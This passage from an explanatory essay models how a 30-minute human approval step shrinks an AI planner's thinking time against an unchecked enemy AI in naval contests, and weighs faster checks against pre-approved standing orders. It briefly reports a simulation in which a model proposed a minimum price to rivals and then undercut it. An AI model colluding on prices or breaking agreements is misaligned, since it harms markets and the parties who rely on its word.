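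Competition can also erase the gains from planning. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight AI chief executives competed in one market. Most lost money on average, and one company's gain could come with losses for the market as a whole. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran rival vending machines for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. A model that had planned its year around that agreement would have had to start again, however detailed its plan.

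What people contribute to an AI-assisted team is less clear. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now be unnecessary. They expect people to remain more useful in long-term strategy, where better analysis brings smaller returns. If they are wrong, human involvement may slow an AI-assisted team down without improving its plans.

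### What human approval costs

Suppose the officers get an AI as fast as the enemy's, but they need 30 minutes to check and approve each order. Approval works like extra waiting time, because the AI has to finish its plan before the officers can read it. With *a* for the approval time, the thinking budget becomes

*d* = *s*(*T* − *w* − *a*)

In the hourly game, with ten minutes for reports to arrive, this leaves 100 × (60 − 10 − 30) = 2,000 minutes, or 33 hours and 20 minutes. The enemy AI, which needs no approval, still has 83 hours and 20 minutes. The table shows how the two sides' times compare if both have to move more often.

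| Decision interval | Officers without AI | AI with human approval | AI without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 33 h 20 min | 83 h 20 min |
| 45 minutes | 35 minutes | 8 h 20 min | 58 h 20 min |
| 40 minutes | 30 minutes | None | 50 h |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Approval comes too late | 16 h 40 min |

In the hourly game, having their own AI cuts the officers' disadvantage from 100-fold to 2.5-fold, even with the approval step. If extra computing power helped as much as it has helped chess programs on average over the decades, the enemy's expected score would fall from 94% to about 64%. Naval battles differ from chess, but the officers would clearly be much better off with an AI.

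Making both AIs faster by the same factor wouldn't change the ratio of 2.5, because the factor cancels out. With hourly moves, the officers' AI would have to be 2.5 times as fast as the enemy's to make up for the time spent on approval. With moves every 45 minutes, it would have to be seven times as fast, and with moves every 40 minutes, no speed would be enough. The enemy would therefore gain from making the moves come faster, even though its own AI would have less time to think about each one.

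How much a 30-minute approval step matters depends on the contest. The step takes longer than the 29 minutes that criminal intruders need, on average, to spread through a computer network. But if the ships have to sail 1,000 km, which takes 27 hours, before the next useful decision, the step takes up only about 2% of the officers' AI's thinking time.

The officers could also approve orders faster. With three minutes per order, their AI would still have 94% as much thinking time as the enemy's, but a person can check only some plans in that time. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and an officer could quickly confirm that the figures in a fuel plan add up. But they also describe strategies whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. An officer who approved such a plan in three minutes would mostly be trusting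 the AI. A hurried check is also likely to miss subtle mistakes like those in the DASH plans, such as a sensor that doesn't suit the weather.

A better way to save time is to approve standing orders before the battle. The officers could spend a day deciding which ships may fire on an approaching torpedo boat, and the AI could apply the rule at once. They could keep the 30-minute check for moves they can't take back, such as entering the mined channel. The enemy would then do best to create situations the standing orders don't cover, because the AI would have to wait for permission again.
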